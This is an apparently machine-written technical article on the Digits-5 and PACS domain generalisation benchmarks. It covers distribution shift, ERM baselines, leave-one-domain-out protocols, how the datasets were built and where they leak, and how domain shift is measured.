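# Digits-5 and PACS as tests of domain generalisation: what their accuracy gaps measure and what they miss

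## Domains, distribution shift and the held-out-domain test

An image classifier that has learned to recognise horses and guitars from photographs, paintings and cartoons often fails on sketches of them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. They took a network already trained on general photographs, trained it further on photos, paintings and cartoons of seven classes, including horse and guitar, and tested it on sketches of the same classes. It named 54% of the sketches correctly. Random guessing would get about 14%, so what the network learned from the other styles carried over to sketches, but only partly.

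Domain generalisation is the problem of training a network on several kinds of data so that it works on a kind absent from its training. The images in the example come from PACS, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built and named after its four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch). Digits-5 combines five collections of digit images and tests domain generalisation on the simpler task of reading a single digit.

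The problem is older than either benchmark. *Domain Generalization*, a 2021 survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, traces it to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on sorting the cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier fitted to past patients did not generalise to new ones, and collecting training data from every new patient was impractical.

### What can shift

Write X for an image and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of image and label turns up. Distribution shift is a difference between P(X,Y) in training and P(X,Y) at test time, which is how Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it. Since P(X,Y) equals P(Y|X) times P(X), and also P(X|Y) times P(Y), it is usual to ask which of these parts has changed. Three cases matter most:

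- **P(X) changes.** The training images are photos of cats and dogs and the test images are cartoons of them, but a cat is still a cat.
- **P(Y) changes.** The training set has equally many images of every class, while in use some classes are far more common than others.
- **P(Y|X) changes.** The annotators of the training set label a drawing of a centaur "horse", and the annotators of the test set label the same drawing "person".

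The first two examples follow the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*. The three shifts are usually called covariate shift, prior probability shift (or label shift) and concept shift, but usage is inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift that contradict one another, two of them from the same paper. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, prefer "semantic shift" for a change in P(Y|X), and they include new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Naming the distribution that changes avoids most of the confusion.

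The three forms also overlap. If horses become twice as common, P(Y) changes, and so does P(X), because more of the images show horses. Holding out a domain can change both the scenery and the mix of labels. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of first-person video, leaves out one recording location at a time, and the location it gives as an example has a different mix of actions from the rest, so the test measures the combined effect of both changes.

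*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) describes a harder problem, which arises with changes in P(Y|X). The training distribution determines P(Y|X) only for the kinds of image it contains. Photos, paintings and cartoons assign essentially no probability to a bare line sketch, so the "training" value of P(Y|X) for that sketch could be anything, as could its difference from the test value. More data from those domains would not resolve this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) says that the domains of PACS change the images but probably not the mapping from image to label. That claim relies on the human judgement that a horse is still a horse in any style, which seems right but is an assumption about the classes, not a measurement.

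To address this, Chen and Xia match each training image with the test images nearest to it, keeping the total distance small (optimal transport), and then compare the labels within the matched pairs. For PACS they measure distance between a network's internal features rather than pixels, so the measured shift depends on the network as well as the images. Adding their two shift terms to the training error gives an upper bound on the test error. On PACS the bound was loose, though it rose and fell with the test error within each training run.

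### Domains and ordinary training

A domain is a set of images of the same classes that share a source or a style, such as sketches or house-number photos. Formally, each domain has its own joint distribution P(X,Y) of images and labels. Domains can differ in ways that aren't visible at a glance. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a person classifier trained on one photo collection scored 99.6% on that collection and 11.8% on another. The network learns from labelled images in the training domains, and the experimenter keeps back the held-out domain for testing.

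The standard baseline is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the labelled images of all the training domains and adjusts the network f to make its average loss on them small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n pooled images, and the loss ℓ penalises wrong or unsure answers. This is ordinary supervised training that ignores which domain an image came from. Researchers also call it "Deep-All" or "source-only". Pooling gives a domain with twice as many images twice the weight, whereas Li and colleagues write the objective with the loss averaged within each domain first, so that every domain counts equally.

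The case for ERM assumes that the training and test distributions are the same. Given enough images, the average loss on the training set then approaches the average loss on new ones. Under distribution shift, this guarantee no longer holds, but that does not determine how far accuracy will fall. Tamang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the missing guarantee that ERM will perform poorly, since the 54% on sketches came from ERM.

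ERM and its rivals all need some assumption about how the test distribution relates to the training data. If it could differ in any way, it could contain the same pictures with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped, and no training method could prepare a model for that. Domain generalisation methods are therefore built on the assumption that some property shared by the training domains will also hold in the next one. CORAL, for example, trains the network so that its internal features have the same mean and covariance in every training domain.

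### Generalisation and adaptation

Domain adaptation is an easier task that uses the same datasets. Both tasks allow labelled images from the training domains. Adaptation also allows unlabelled images from the test domain during training, whereas domain generalisation allows no data from that domain. In the sketch example, an adaptation method could train on thousands of sketches without labels such as "horse".

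Using unlabelled images from the test domain can raise accuracy a great deal. *Dynamic Instance Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports results on Digits-5 with each collection in turn as the test domain. Training on the other four collections alone gave an average accuracy of 80.3%, while the paper's own method, which also uses unlabelled test-domain images, reached 94.5%. The paper cites earlier work for the baseline figure, so differences in training may explain some of the 14-point gap. Even so, the gap is much larger than the usual differences between domain generalisation methods. For example, *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) lists accuracies on PACS of 85.5% for ERM and 86.2% for CORAL.

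The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because they use the same datasets and often methods with the same names. *T-SVDNet* (2021) evaluates an adaptation method on both Digits-5 and PACS. So does *Inferring Latent Domains for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2021), though it states that it does not address domain generalisation. DANN, which uses an adversarial network to make features from different domains look alike, appears as an adaptation method in the Digits-5 table above and as a domain generalisation method in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. It can match the training domains to the test domain in adaptation, but only to each other in domain generalisation.

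In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) advise readers to ignore what a paper calls its task and list the data its method used. If a method trains on unlabelled images from the held-out domain, its task is domain adaptation, not domain generalisation.

### The leave-one-domain-out test

The usual test of domain generalisation holds out each domain in turn:

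1. Set one domain aside, images and labels both.
2. Pool the labelled images of the remaining domains and reserve a small part for validation. Li and colleagues reserved one image in ten.
3. Train the network on the rest, and choose its settings by a rule fixed in advance.
4. Without further training, classify the images of the held-out domain. The share it gets right is the held-out accuracy.
5. Start again with a fresh copy of the initial network and a different held-out domain. When every domain has had its turn, average the held-out accuracies.

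PACS needs four such runs and Digits-5 needs five. The headline score therefore describes a training method and not any one network. It also gives each domain equal weight, however many images the domain has and however hard it is. The original PACS results show what the averaging can hide:

| Held-out domain | ERM | uDICA | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 63.30 | 64.57 | 62.86 |
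| Cartoon | 63.13 | 64.54 | 66.97 |
| Photo | 87.70 | 91.78 | 89.50 |
| Sketch | 54.07 | 51.12 | 57.51 |
| Average | 67.05 | 68.00 | 69.21 |

uDICA, an older method that works on fixed features from a pretrained network, has a higher average accuracy than ERM but scores three points lower on sketches, the hardest domain. Li and colleagues attribute its good average mostly to its accuracy on photos, which they consider the least useful domain to generalise to because photos are already plentiful. Some researchers report the worst held-out accuracy instead of the average, and by that measure ERM beats uDICA.

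Other protocols use the same images. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) trains on photos alone and tests on the other three PACS domains; for digits, it trains only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tests on the other four collections. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) trains on two PACS domains and tests on the other two. Its ERM baseline averages 72% after training on paintings and photos, and 91% after training on paintings and sketches. This difference comes from the choice of domains alone, so a PACS score is hard to interpret without knowing which domains were used for training and which for testing.

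### From a score to a claim about robustness

Researchers care about accuracy on held-out images, such as sketches of guitars, mainly because they infer that a method with higher accuracy is more robust to distribution shift in general, including shifts that nobody has tested. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025), for example, concludes from results on digits, PACS and a third image dataset that its method is "a promising solution for real-world applications".

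Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call domain generalisation "the best approximation to real prediction problems", because deployed systems meet differences that nobody foresaw. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not show that the four styles of picture in PACS, or the five sources of digits in Digits-5, are a good sample of those differences.

One theory would justify the inference. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes a line of work, begun by Blanchard and colleagues, which assumes that the training domains and all future test domains are random draws from a single distribution over domains. The theory bounds the gap between the average loss on M training domains and the average over all possible domains. Part of that bound shrinks only as 1/√M, however many images each domain has. A PACS run has three training domains, and halving that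 part of the bound would take twelve. The theorem covers a particular family of classifiers on two-class problems, so it gives no usable figure for a deep network on PACS, but it does show that adding images to the existing domains cannot make up for having few domains.

The assumption of random draws suits the blood samples the field began with, since patients are numerous and a clinic's next patient plausibly comes from the same population as its earlier ones. It suits PACS much less well, because Li and colleagues picked its four styles by hand to be as different from one another as possible.

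## How Digits-5 is built

The five domains of Digits-5 are existing digit collections, some of them derived from others. Like the four styles of PACS, they are not a random sample. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended into photographs, and the makers of Synthetic Digits designed them to resemble SVHN, a collection of house numbers. An experimenter who holds out one domain therefore leaves a closely related one in the training data. How much the related domain helps varies widely between pairs.

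### The five collections

All five have the same ten classes, the digits 0 to 9, so random guessing gets about 10%.

- **MNIST**: 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, light on a plain dark background. Each is 28 × 28 pixels in grey, with the digit centred and scaled to a standard size.
- **USPS**: 9,298 grey images of handwritten digits from US mail, only 16 × 16 pixels each.
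- **SVHN** (Street View House Numbers): 73,257 training and 26,032 test images, 32 × 32 pixels in colour, cropped from Google Street View. Several digits can appear in one image, and the label names the one in the centre.
- **MNIST-M**: 59,001 training and 9,001 test images in colour, each an MNIST digit blended into a patch of a photograph.
- **Synthetic Digits**: nearly 490,000 colour images, 32 × 32 pixels, which a program drew from Windows fonts.

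Papers disagree on the size of an MNIST-M image. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives it as 32 × 32 pixels, while *Incremental Unsupervised Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2020) gives 28 × 28. The difference matters little, because a network needs a single input size and experimenters resize the images anyway. The 2020 paper shrinks all its digits to 28 × 28. *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017) instead enlarges MNIST to 32 × 32 and copies its one grey channel three times to match the colour images of SVHN.

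The best-known Digits-5 results come from *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018). The paper's small network has three convolutional layers and takes three colour channels, and its layer sizes fit a 32 × 32 input. Peng and colleagues must therefore have resized the greyscale MNIST and USPS images and copied their single channel into all three, or done something similar. Because the three channels are identical, a network can tell these images from colour ones without reading the digit.

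### Which domains resemble each other

Among the Digits-5 datasets that are not derived from one another, MNIST and USPS are the most similar pair. Both contain greyscale images of single handwritten digits on a plain background, and they differ mainly in their writers, scanning and resolution. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) treats the shift between them as easy and the shift from SVHN to MNIST as challenging.

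MNIST-M is a different case, since its digits are MNIST digits. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky made it for *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). They took random patches from a set of colour photographs and combined each with a digit, pixel by pixel and separately for red, green and blue:

output = |digit − photo|

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The photo stays unchanged where the digit image is black (0) and is inverted to 1 − photo where the digit has a stroke (1). A stroke across an orange patch with values (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) comes out blue, at (0.1, 0.4, 0.8). A stroke across a mid-grey patch disappears, because 1 − 0.5 is 0.5. People can still read most of the results easily, but a network trained on MNIST does badly because every stroke in its training data was light and every background dark. The shapes of the digits do not change, so this pair of datasets isolates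 the effect of colour and background.

Synthetic Digits come from the same 2014 paper. Ganin and Lempitsky varied the font, position, orientation, colours and blur, and chose the amount of variation by hand to simulate SVHN. They also copied SVHN's labelling rule. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) describes the images as containing one, two or three digits, with the central digit as the label. The largest remaining difference from SVHN is the clutter behind its real house numbers.

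*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer paper on the same method, reports these accuracies for ordinary training on a single domain. The last column is the target-trained ceiling, the accuracy of a network trained on labelled images of the test domain.

| Training domain | Test domain | Accuracy (%) | Target-trained ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Digits | SVHN | 86.7 | 92.2 |
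| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9 | 99.4 |
| MNIST | MNIST-M | 52.3 | 96.0 |
| MNIST | SVHN | about 25 | 92.2 |

The figures vary somewhat between papers. From MNIST to MNIST-M, the 2014 paper reported 57.5%, the 2015 paper reported 52.3%, and *Domain Separation Networks* reported 56.6% from a rerun. However, the differences between dataset pairs are much larger than this variation.

Synthetic Digits imitates SVHN well enough that a network trained on it comes within six points of one trained on real house numbers. When SVHN is the held-out domain, no SVHN image enters training, but the people who made Synthetic Digits, one of the training domains, had studied SVHN and copied it. The test therefore measures how well a simulation transfers to the conditions it imitates. This is a realistic situation, since engineers do build simulations of the conditions they expect, but it is a poor stand-in for a shift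 that nobody foresaw.

The difficulty of a shift depends on its direction. A network trained on SVHN reaches 55% accuracy on MNIST, but one trained on MNIST reaches only 25% on SVHN. The 2015 paper explains this by the greater diversity of SVHN. Its images vary in scale, blur, contrast, rotation and background, so a plain digit on black is not far outside what the network was trained on. A network trained on MNIST has not been trained on such variation, or on images with neighbouring digits that it should ignore. MNIST is not simply an easy special case of SVHN, though, or the accuracy would be well above 55%. *Domain Separation Networks* points out that the handwritten digits in MNIST vary in shape and thickness, while the shapes of the house-number digits in SVHN hardly vary.

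The five domains fall roughly into two families, with MNIST, USPS and MNIST-M in one and SVHN and Synthetic Digits in the other. Holding out a single domain always leaves part of its family in the training data. For a harder test, an experimenter could hold out SVHN and Synthetic Digits together, and the 25% in the table gives some idea of how much harder that might be.

### The sample that Peng and colleagues used

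The full collections differ in size by a factor of about fifty, so Peng and colleagues sampled the four larger ones. They drew 25,000 training images and 9,000 test images from each of MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and Synthetic Digits. USPS has only 9,298 images, so they used all of them as one domain.

Peng and colleagues took this scheme from *Deep Cocktail Network* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which describes the same numbers under the name "Digits-five". Xu and colleagues reported results for only two test domains, SVHN and MNIST-M, while Peng and colleagues tested on each of the five in turn. The two papers' results on SVHN and MNIST-M are close. With pooled training and no adaptation, Xu and colleagues got 72.2% on SVHN and 64.1% on MNIST-M, and Peng and colleagues got 71.5% and 63.7%.

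Equal samples keep Synthetic Digits from dominating the pooled loss, but they discard about 95% of that domain's training images, compared with 58% of MNIST's. When SVHN is the held-out domain, the training pool contains 25,000 images each from MNIST, MNIST-M and Synthetic Digits, plus the USPS images. About 70% of this pool is handwriting, and the other 30% comes from Synthetic Digits, the only training domain that resembles house numbers.

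That probably lowers accuracy. Training on Synthetic Digits alone, with nearly all its images, gave 86.7% on SVHN in the table above, while the pool that includes a sample of them gave 71.5%. The two experiments used different networks, so the 15-point gap has more than one cause. Zhao and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, with one network and 20,000 images per domain. Their best single training domain, presumably Synthetic Digits, gave 81.4% on SVHN, and pooling it with MNIST and MNIST-M lowered this to 77.1%. They picked the best single domain by its test accuracy, which inflates its score a little, but even so the two extra domains did not help. Pooling also gave lower accuracy than the best single domain when the test domain was MNIST (93.8% against 96.4%), but higher accuracy when it was MNIST-M (56.1% against 51.9%).

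Four of the five domains have separate training and test samples, but USPS is described only as an entire dataset. This is harmless for domain generalisation, since a held-out domain contributes nothing to training. An adaptation method, however, could be tested on the same USPS images it adapted to.

### The same handwriting in two domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out a problem with Rotated MNIST, a benchmark whose domains are MNIST digits rotated by different angles. If the same handwritten 4 appears at 15 degrees in a training domain and at 30 degrees in the held-out domain, test data have leaked into training, and the network may recognise that image instead of generalising. Their version of the benchmark therefore uses different digit images in each domain.

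MNIST and MNIST-M could leak in the same way. It depends on which MNIST images lie behind the MNIST-M test set, and Ganin and Lempitsky write only that they blended digits "from the original set". The sizes of the released subsets give a strong hint:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| MNIST-M | 59,001 | 9,001 |
| Difference | 999 | 999 |

Based on the image counts, MNIST-M most likely takes its training images from MNIST's training set and its test images from MNIST's test set, leaving out 999 from each. Settling this would require comparing the strokes image by image.

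If the inference is right, the protocol of Peng and colleagues has no leak of this kind, because it takes labelled images from the training subsets and test images from the test subsets. No digit in the training sample of either MNIST or MNIST-M then appears in the test sample of the other. The 9,000 MNIST-M test images are all but one of the images in the released test subset.

Other protocols on the same data would leak training digits into the test set. Experiments on PACS commonly test on every image of the held-out domain. Suppose an experimenter does this with MNIST-M, training on the 25,000 MNIST training images and testing on all 34,000 sampled MNIST-M images. If both training samples are random and independent, each of the 25,000 MNIST-M training images has a 25,000 in 60,000 chance that its digit is also in the MNIST training sample. About 10,400 test images, or 31% of the test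 set, would then share a digit with the training data. Merging the original training and test subsets and splitting them afresh causes a similar problem. Experimenters can avoid both problems by splitting the underlying MNIST digits once and applying the same split to both domains.

Such a leak would probably matter more when MNIST is the held-out domain than when MNIST-M is. Networks trained on MNIST score only 52% to 57% on MNIST-M, so any digits repeated from training cannot have helped much. When MNIST is held out, accuracy is already above 90%, and a few points gained from repeated digits could be as large as the difference between two methods.

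A subtler version of this problem affects adaptation methods even under the clean split. Many of the unlabelled MNIST-M images they train on are altered copies of labelled images in the MNIST sample. This does not leak test data, but it makes the two domains unusually easy to match. In practice, unlabelled images from a new domain do not come with labelled copies.

### Results with and without target images

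Peng and colleagues ran each setting five times. The first column of results below is for ERM, and the second is for their best method, M³SDA-β.

| Held-out domain | Pooled training (%) | M³SDA-β (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M | 63.70 | 72.82 | 9.12 |
| MNIST | 92.30 | 98.43 | 6.13 |
| USPS | 90.71 | 96.14 | 5.43 |
| SVHN | 71.51 | 81.32 | 9.81 |
| Synthetic Digits | 83.44 | 89.58 | 6.14 |
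| Average | 80.33 | 87.65 | 7.32 |

The first column is a domain generalisation result, and its average matches the 80.3% baseline in *Dynamic Instance Domain Adaptation*. The second is a domain adaptation result, because M³SDA-β uses unlabelled images from the held-out domain, in two ways:

1. It computes the mean and the mean square of the network's internal features in every domain, and trains the network to bring these statistics together, both between each training domain and the target and between the training domains themselves.
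2. It gives each training domain a pair of classifiers. In alternating steps, it trains the pairs to disagree as much as possible on target images, and then trains the features so that the disagreement shrinks.

The method as described also makes light use of target labels. To combine the final classifiers, it weights each training domain by the target accuracy of a model trained on that domain alone, which can't be computed without target labels. The effect is probably small. On DomainNet, a much larger dataset from the same paper, these weights added 0.7 points over a plain average.

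Peng and colleagues also tested a variant that matches the training domains to one another but not to the target. It averaged 81.5% on Digits-5. Assuming it made no other use of target images, this variant is the closest thing in the paper to a domain generalisation method. It beat pooled training by 1.2 points, while the full method beat pooled training by 7.3. Most of the full method's gain therefore seems to come from having images of the test domain.

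The gain also depends on the baseline. In the same experiment, the full method gains ten points over a baseline of 77.7%, which keeps the training domains separate and combines their classifiers. It gains 7.3 points over simple pooling, which is a stronger baseline.

Training with target images does not guarantee an improvement, either. With SVHN held out, two older adaptation methods, DAN and DANN, reached 67.8% and 68.5% on the pooled data, below the 71.5% reached without adaptation. Matching the features of house numbers to those of a pool that is mostly handwriting can evidently lower accuracy. The table gives little support to Peng and colleagues' suspicion that such negative transfer explains the low scores on MNIST-M, since ordinary training also has its lowest score there and M³SDA-β improves on it by nine points. MNIST-M just seems to be hard for a network whose other training data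 mostly have plain strokes or plain backgrounds.

### Variants under similar names

Several other benchmarks use some of the same collections. Zhao and colleagues leave out USPS and test on three of the remaining four domains. *mDALU* (Gong, Dai and colleagues, 2020) uses only MNIST, Synthetic Digits and SVHN, and in its main experiment each training domain has labels for half of the digits. Digits-DG, which was built for domain generalisation, has the same four domains as Zhao and colleagues' set but far fewer images, 24,000 in all.

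| Version | Domains | Labelled images per training domain | Test domains | Average without adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | all five | 25,000 (USPS 9,298) | all five | 80.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | all five | 25,000 (USPS 9,298) | SVHN, MNIST-M | 68.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | without USPS | 20,000 | MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN | 75.7 |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST, Synthetic Digits, SVHN | half of the classes | all three | 60.7 |
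| Digits-DG | without USPS | 6,000 before any validation split | all four | – |

The averages in the last column range over 20 points, and none of that spread is due to a method. The first two rows describe the same experiment, but Xu and colleagues have the lower average because they report only the two hardest domains. Digits-DG drops USPS, one of the two easiest test domains, so its average would tend to be lower than a Digits-5 average for the same method, even without the smaller training set. Gong and colleagues use the same network as Peng and colleagues, but their baseline gets 43.4% on SVHN, compared with 71.5% for Peng and colleagues. The difference seems to be mostly due to the missing labels.

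### Digits-5 in 2025 and 2026

Peng and colleagues already considered digits close to solved for domain adaptation in 2018. They cited a method with about 99% accuracy and gave this saturation as a reason for building DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Researchers were still using the digits in 2025 and 2026, partly because the images are tiny and experiments on them need little compute.

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* trains on MNIST alone, so training on SVHN can't raise accuracy on Synthetic Digits, or the reverse, as happens in the usual test. But the average then combines very different tasks. USPS is more plain handwriting, MNIST-M is MNIST in new colours, and ordinary training on MNIST reached only about 25% on SVHN. A method could raise this average considerably by handling colour and clutter, and the result would reveal little about other kinds of shift.

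Digits-5 is also used in federated learning, where several clients, such as hospitals or phones, train one network together without sharing their images. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. The five collections make this easy to simulate, with one domain per client, so that the clients' images differ in appearance but cover the same classes. Many of these experiments test on new images from the same clients, so the score measures how well one network handles five domains it was trained on. To measure domain generalisation, the experimenter has to keep one client out of training altogether. Because some collections share source images, the MNIST and MNIST-M clients may also hold copies of the same digits, which real clients with separate data would not.

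## How PACS is built

PACS, like Digits-5, draws on existing collections. But Li and colleagues assembled it specifically to test domain generalisation, because they considered the benchmarks of the time too easy and poorly motivated.

Those benchmarks contained only photos. Office's domains are Amazon product photos, webcam pictures and SLR pictures. VLCS combines four photo collections that share five classes. According to *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023), one of the four mostly shows single objects and the other three show whole scenes.

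Deep networks had already closed much of the gap between such domains. Li and colleagues took AlexNet, pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet, and trained it further on the pooled training domains of VLCS. Its accuracy on the held-out domains averaged 72.0%, compared with 68.6% for the best earlier domain generalisation method. The comparison is not quite even, because the earlier methods used fixed features while AlexNet could adjust all its layers. Still, Li and colleagues' own method reached only 72.1%, so on VLCS it was barely distinguishable from ordinary training. They estimated that the accuracy gap in PACS is about twice that in VLCS.

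### Is it easier to label a few cartoons?

Li and colleagues argued that domain generalisation is worth the trouble when the test domain has too few images to train on, as with sketches or a particular style of art. A network then has to learn from a common kind of image, such as photos, and work on a rare one. They thought the method was poorly motivated when the test images are themselves photos, because photos are plentiful. Someone who needs a classifier for webcam pictures can collect some and label them.

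Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reply that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them. They suggest that medical images from different hospitals, or self-driving cars in different cities, would be more realistic tests. They also ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photorealistic images to recognise a cartoon.

Cartoons do not seem especially rare. *Artistic Object Recognition by Unsupervised Style Adaptation* (2018) describes a dataset with 5,047 cartoons of ten kinds of animal, found through Google Image Search. Sketches of everyday objects are not especially rare either. PACS has more than twice as many sketches as photos, and DomainNet has 69,128 sketches and 172,500 quick drawings, according to TensorFlow's *domainnet* page. DomainNet has 345 classes, with an average of about 200 sketches and 500 quick drawings each.

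A better argument for narrower tasks is that images of some subjects and styles are scarce. The 1,391 paintings also gathered for the animal dataset included no giraffes or zebras. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a face dataset with the same four styles as PACS, still reports a shortage of sketches. A benchmark can't really test extreme scarcity, though, because measuring accuracy requires labelled images. With only 100 test images and an accuracy near 54%, the standard error would be about five percentage points.

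Labelling a few images also works only if they cover the classes, and labelling just one class can be worse than labelling none. Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021), in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a network on PACS art paintings and tested it on sketches, where it scored 61.7%. When they replaced the giraffe paintings with giraffe sketches, accuracy fell to 13%, because the network had seen sketches only of giraffes and classified every sketch as one. Adding sketches of elephants raised accuracy to 55.7%, and with sketches of six of the seven classes it reached 96.5%.

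### The images

PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes. Li and colleagues chose classes that their sources had in common. Photos came from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, and art paintings and cartoons from Google Images. Sketchy pairs its sketches with photos of the same objects, so PACS may contain a few such pairs. The photo and sketch in a pair would show the same pose but share no pixels, so these pairs are a much smaller problem than the digits repeated across MNIST and MNIST-M.

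The images are in colour and measure 227 × 227 pixels. They divide among classes and domains as follows:

| | Photo | Art painting | Cartoon | Sketch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 189 | 379 | 389 | 772 | 1,729 |
| Elephant | 202 | 255 | 457 | 740 | 1,654 |
| Giraffe | 182 | 285 | 346 | 753 | 1,566 |
| Guitar | 186 | 184 | 135 | 608 | 1,113 |
| Horse | 199 | 201 | 324 | 816 | 1,540 |
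| House | 280 | 295 | 288 | 80 | 943 |
| Person | 432 | 449 | 405 | 160 | 1,446 |
| Total | 1,670 | 2,048 | 2,344 | 3,929 | 9,991 |

The domain totals match those in Dutta (2022), *Fuse and Attend*. The class totals are consistent with *RADAR* (2026), which lists the number of images per class in a 90% training sample. Each of its counts is within three images of 90% of the total here.

The sketch domain has ten times as many horses as houses, and people make up 26% of the photos but 4% of the sketches. These counts are hard to reconcile with the description of PACS as "balanced" in *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*. *Using Diffusion Models as Generative Replay in Continual Federated Learning* (2024) also notes that the class mix differs between domains. Holding out a domain therefore changes P(Y) as well as the style of the images.

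The mix of classes differs between styles, which could affect scores quite a lot. The four animals, which are easy to confuse with one another, make up 46% of the photos, 55% of the art paintings, 65% of the cartoons and 78% of the sketches. A network that got 60% of animals and 90% of everything else right in every style would score 76% on photos and 67% on sketches. The difference of almost ten points would come entirely from the mix of classes. A network could also misclassify every sketched house and lose only two points. Averaging the accuracies of the seven classes would remove the effect of this imbalance.

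When any domain other than sketch is held out, sketches make up 47% to 51% of the pooled training images. Pooling the images without reweighting them therefore gives a lot of weight to the domain that was meant to represent scarce data.

### What changes between domains

The class list is the same in every domain, and an image usually shows one main object near the centre. What changes is how the object looks and how much surrounds it. Li and colleagues describe the domains as a range of abstraction, from photos, the least abstract, to sketches, the most abstract. The six pairs differ roughly like this:

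| Pair | What changes most | What mostly carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and art painting | Brushwork replaces natural texture; colours shift | Shading, background, proportions |
| Photo and cartoon | Texture and shading flatten; proportions become exaggerated; backgrounds simplify | Some typical colours, main parts |
| Photo and sketch | Colour, texture, shading and background largely disappear | Rough outline, main parts |
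| Art painting and cartoon | Flat colour replaces brushwork; outlines become bolder | Colour, some background |
| Art painting and sketch | Colour, texture, shading and background largely disappear | Rough outline, main parts |
| Cartoon and sketch | Colour and filled areas disappear | Drawn outlines, simplified shapes |

These are only tendencies. A loose watercolour may be closer to a cartoon than to a photo. Dataset builders also choose some of the boundaries between domains. *Face4FairShifts*, for example, excluded black-and-white images from its art domain to keep it distinct from sketches.

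Sketches differ most from the other domains. *Permuted AdaIN* (2020) describes them as mostly outlines without texture, and Dutta points out that few of their pixels carry information. A network that recognises giraffes by their coat pattern can use it in photos and many paintings, but in a sketch it has to use shape, such as the long neck.

Li and colleagues' method gives each training domain its own version of the network, built from shared components, and the amount of sharing can differ between layers. The domains shared heavily in the early layers, whichever domain was held out, and shared little in the last layers. In the fifth convolutional layer, photos, paintings and cartoons could share more when sketches were held out.

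As with the digits, how well a network transfers depends on which domain it was trained on. Sivaprasad and colleagues trained a separate network on each domain and tested it on the others. Features learned from art paintings helped to separate the classes in almost all four domains, while features learned from sketches were inadequate in every other domain. This is probably because paintings contain outlines as well as colour and texture, so a network trained on them can learn several cues. A network trained on sketches doesn't learn to handle colour or busy backgrounds, just as one trained on MNIST doesn't learn to handle the varied images of house numbers.

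### Measuring the shift with a divergence

Li and colleagues also measured the shift without training a classifier on PACS. Their method has four steps:

1. Pass each image through a network pretrained on ImageNet and record the activations of its seventh layer, known as DECAF₇ features.
2. Average these features over all images of a domain, which gives one vector μ per domain.
3. Turn the vector into positive numbers that sum to one, using the softmax function: pₖ = exp(μₖ) / Σₗ exp(μₗ).
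4. Compare a training domain p with a test domain q by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero only when p and q are identical.

For n training domains and m test domains, the measured shift is

D = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ KL(pᵢ‖qⱼ)

where the weight λᵢ corrects for the unequal sizes of the training domains. A standard PACS run has n = 3 and m = 1. Averaged over the choice of held-out domain, D was clearly higher for PACS than for VLCS. A two-dimensional plot of the features agreed: PACS images clustered by domain, while the four VLCS collections mostly overlapped.

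This is reasonable evidence that PACS has the larger shift in appearance, but the divergence compares only the average features of each domain, so two domains with very different images could still have a divergence of zero. The average also depends on the class mix. Animals make up 78% of the sketches but only 46% of the photos, so the two domains would probably have different average features even if the same artist had drawn every image.

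Another problem is that the softmax outputs pₖ depend on the scale of the features. They sum to one, but they are not the probabilities of anything in the domain. If two features average (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another, the divergence is 0.46. Doubling every feature and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged but raises the divergence to 1.52. Comparing PACS with VLCS through the same network avoids most of this problem, but the absolute value of D means little.

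Sivaprasad and colleagues used a better summary of the features, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It compares the covariances of the features as well as their means:

d² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the mean feature vectors of the training and test images, and C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices. In one experiment they added training domains one at a time while keeping the number of training images constant. With each addition the distance to the held-out domain fell and accuracy rose. They concluded that the distance fully explains accuracy in the standard test.

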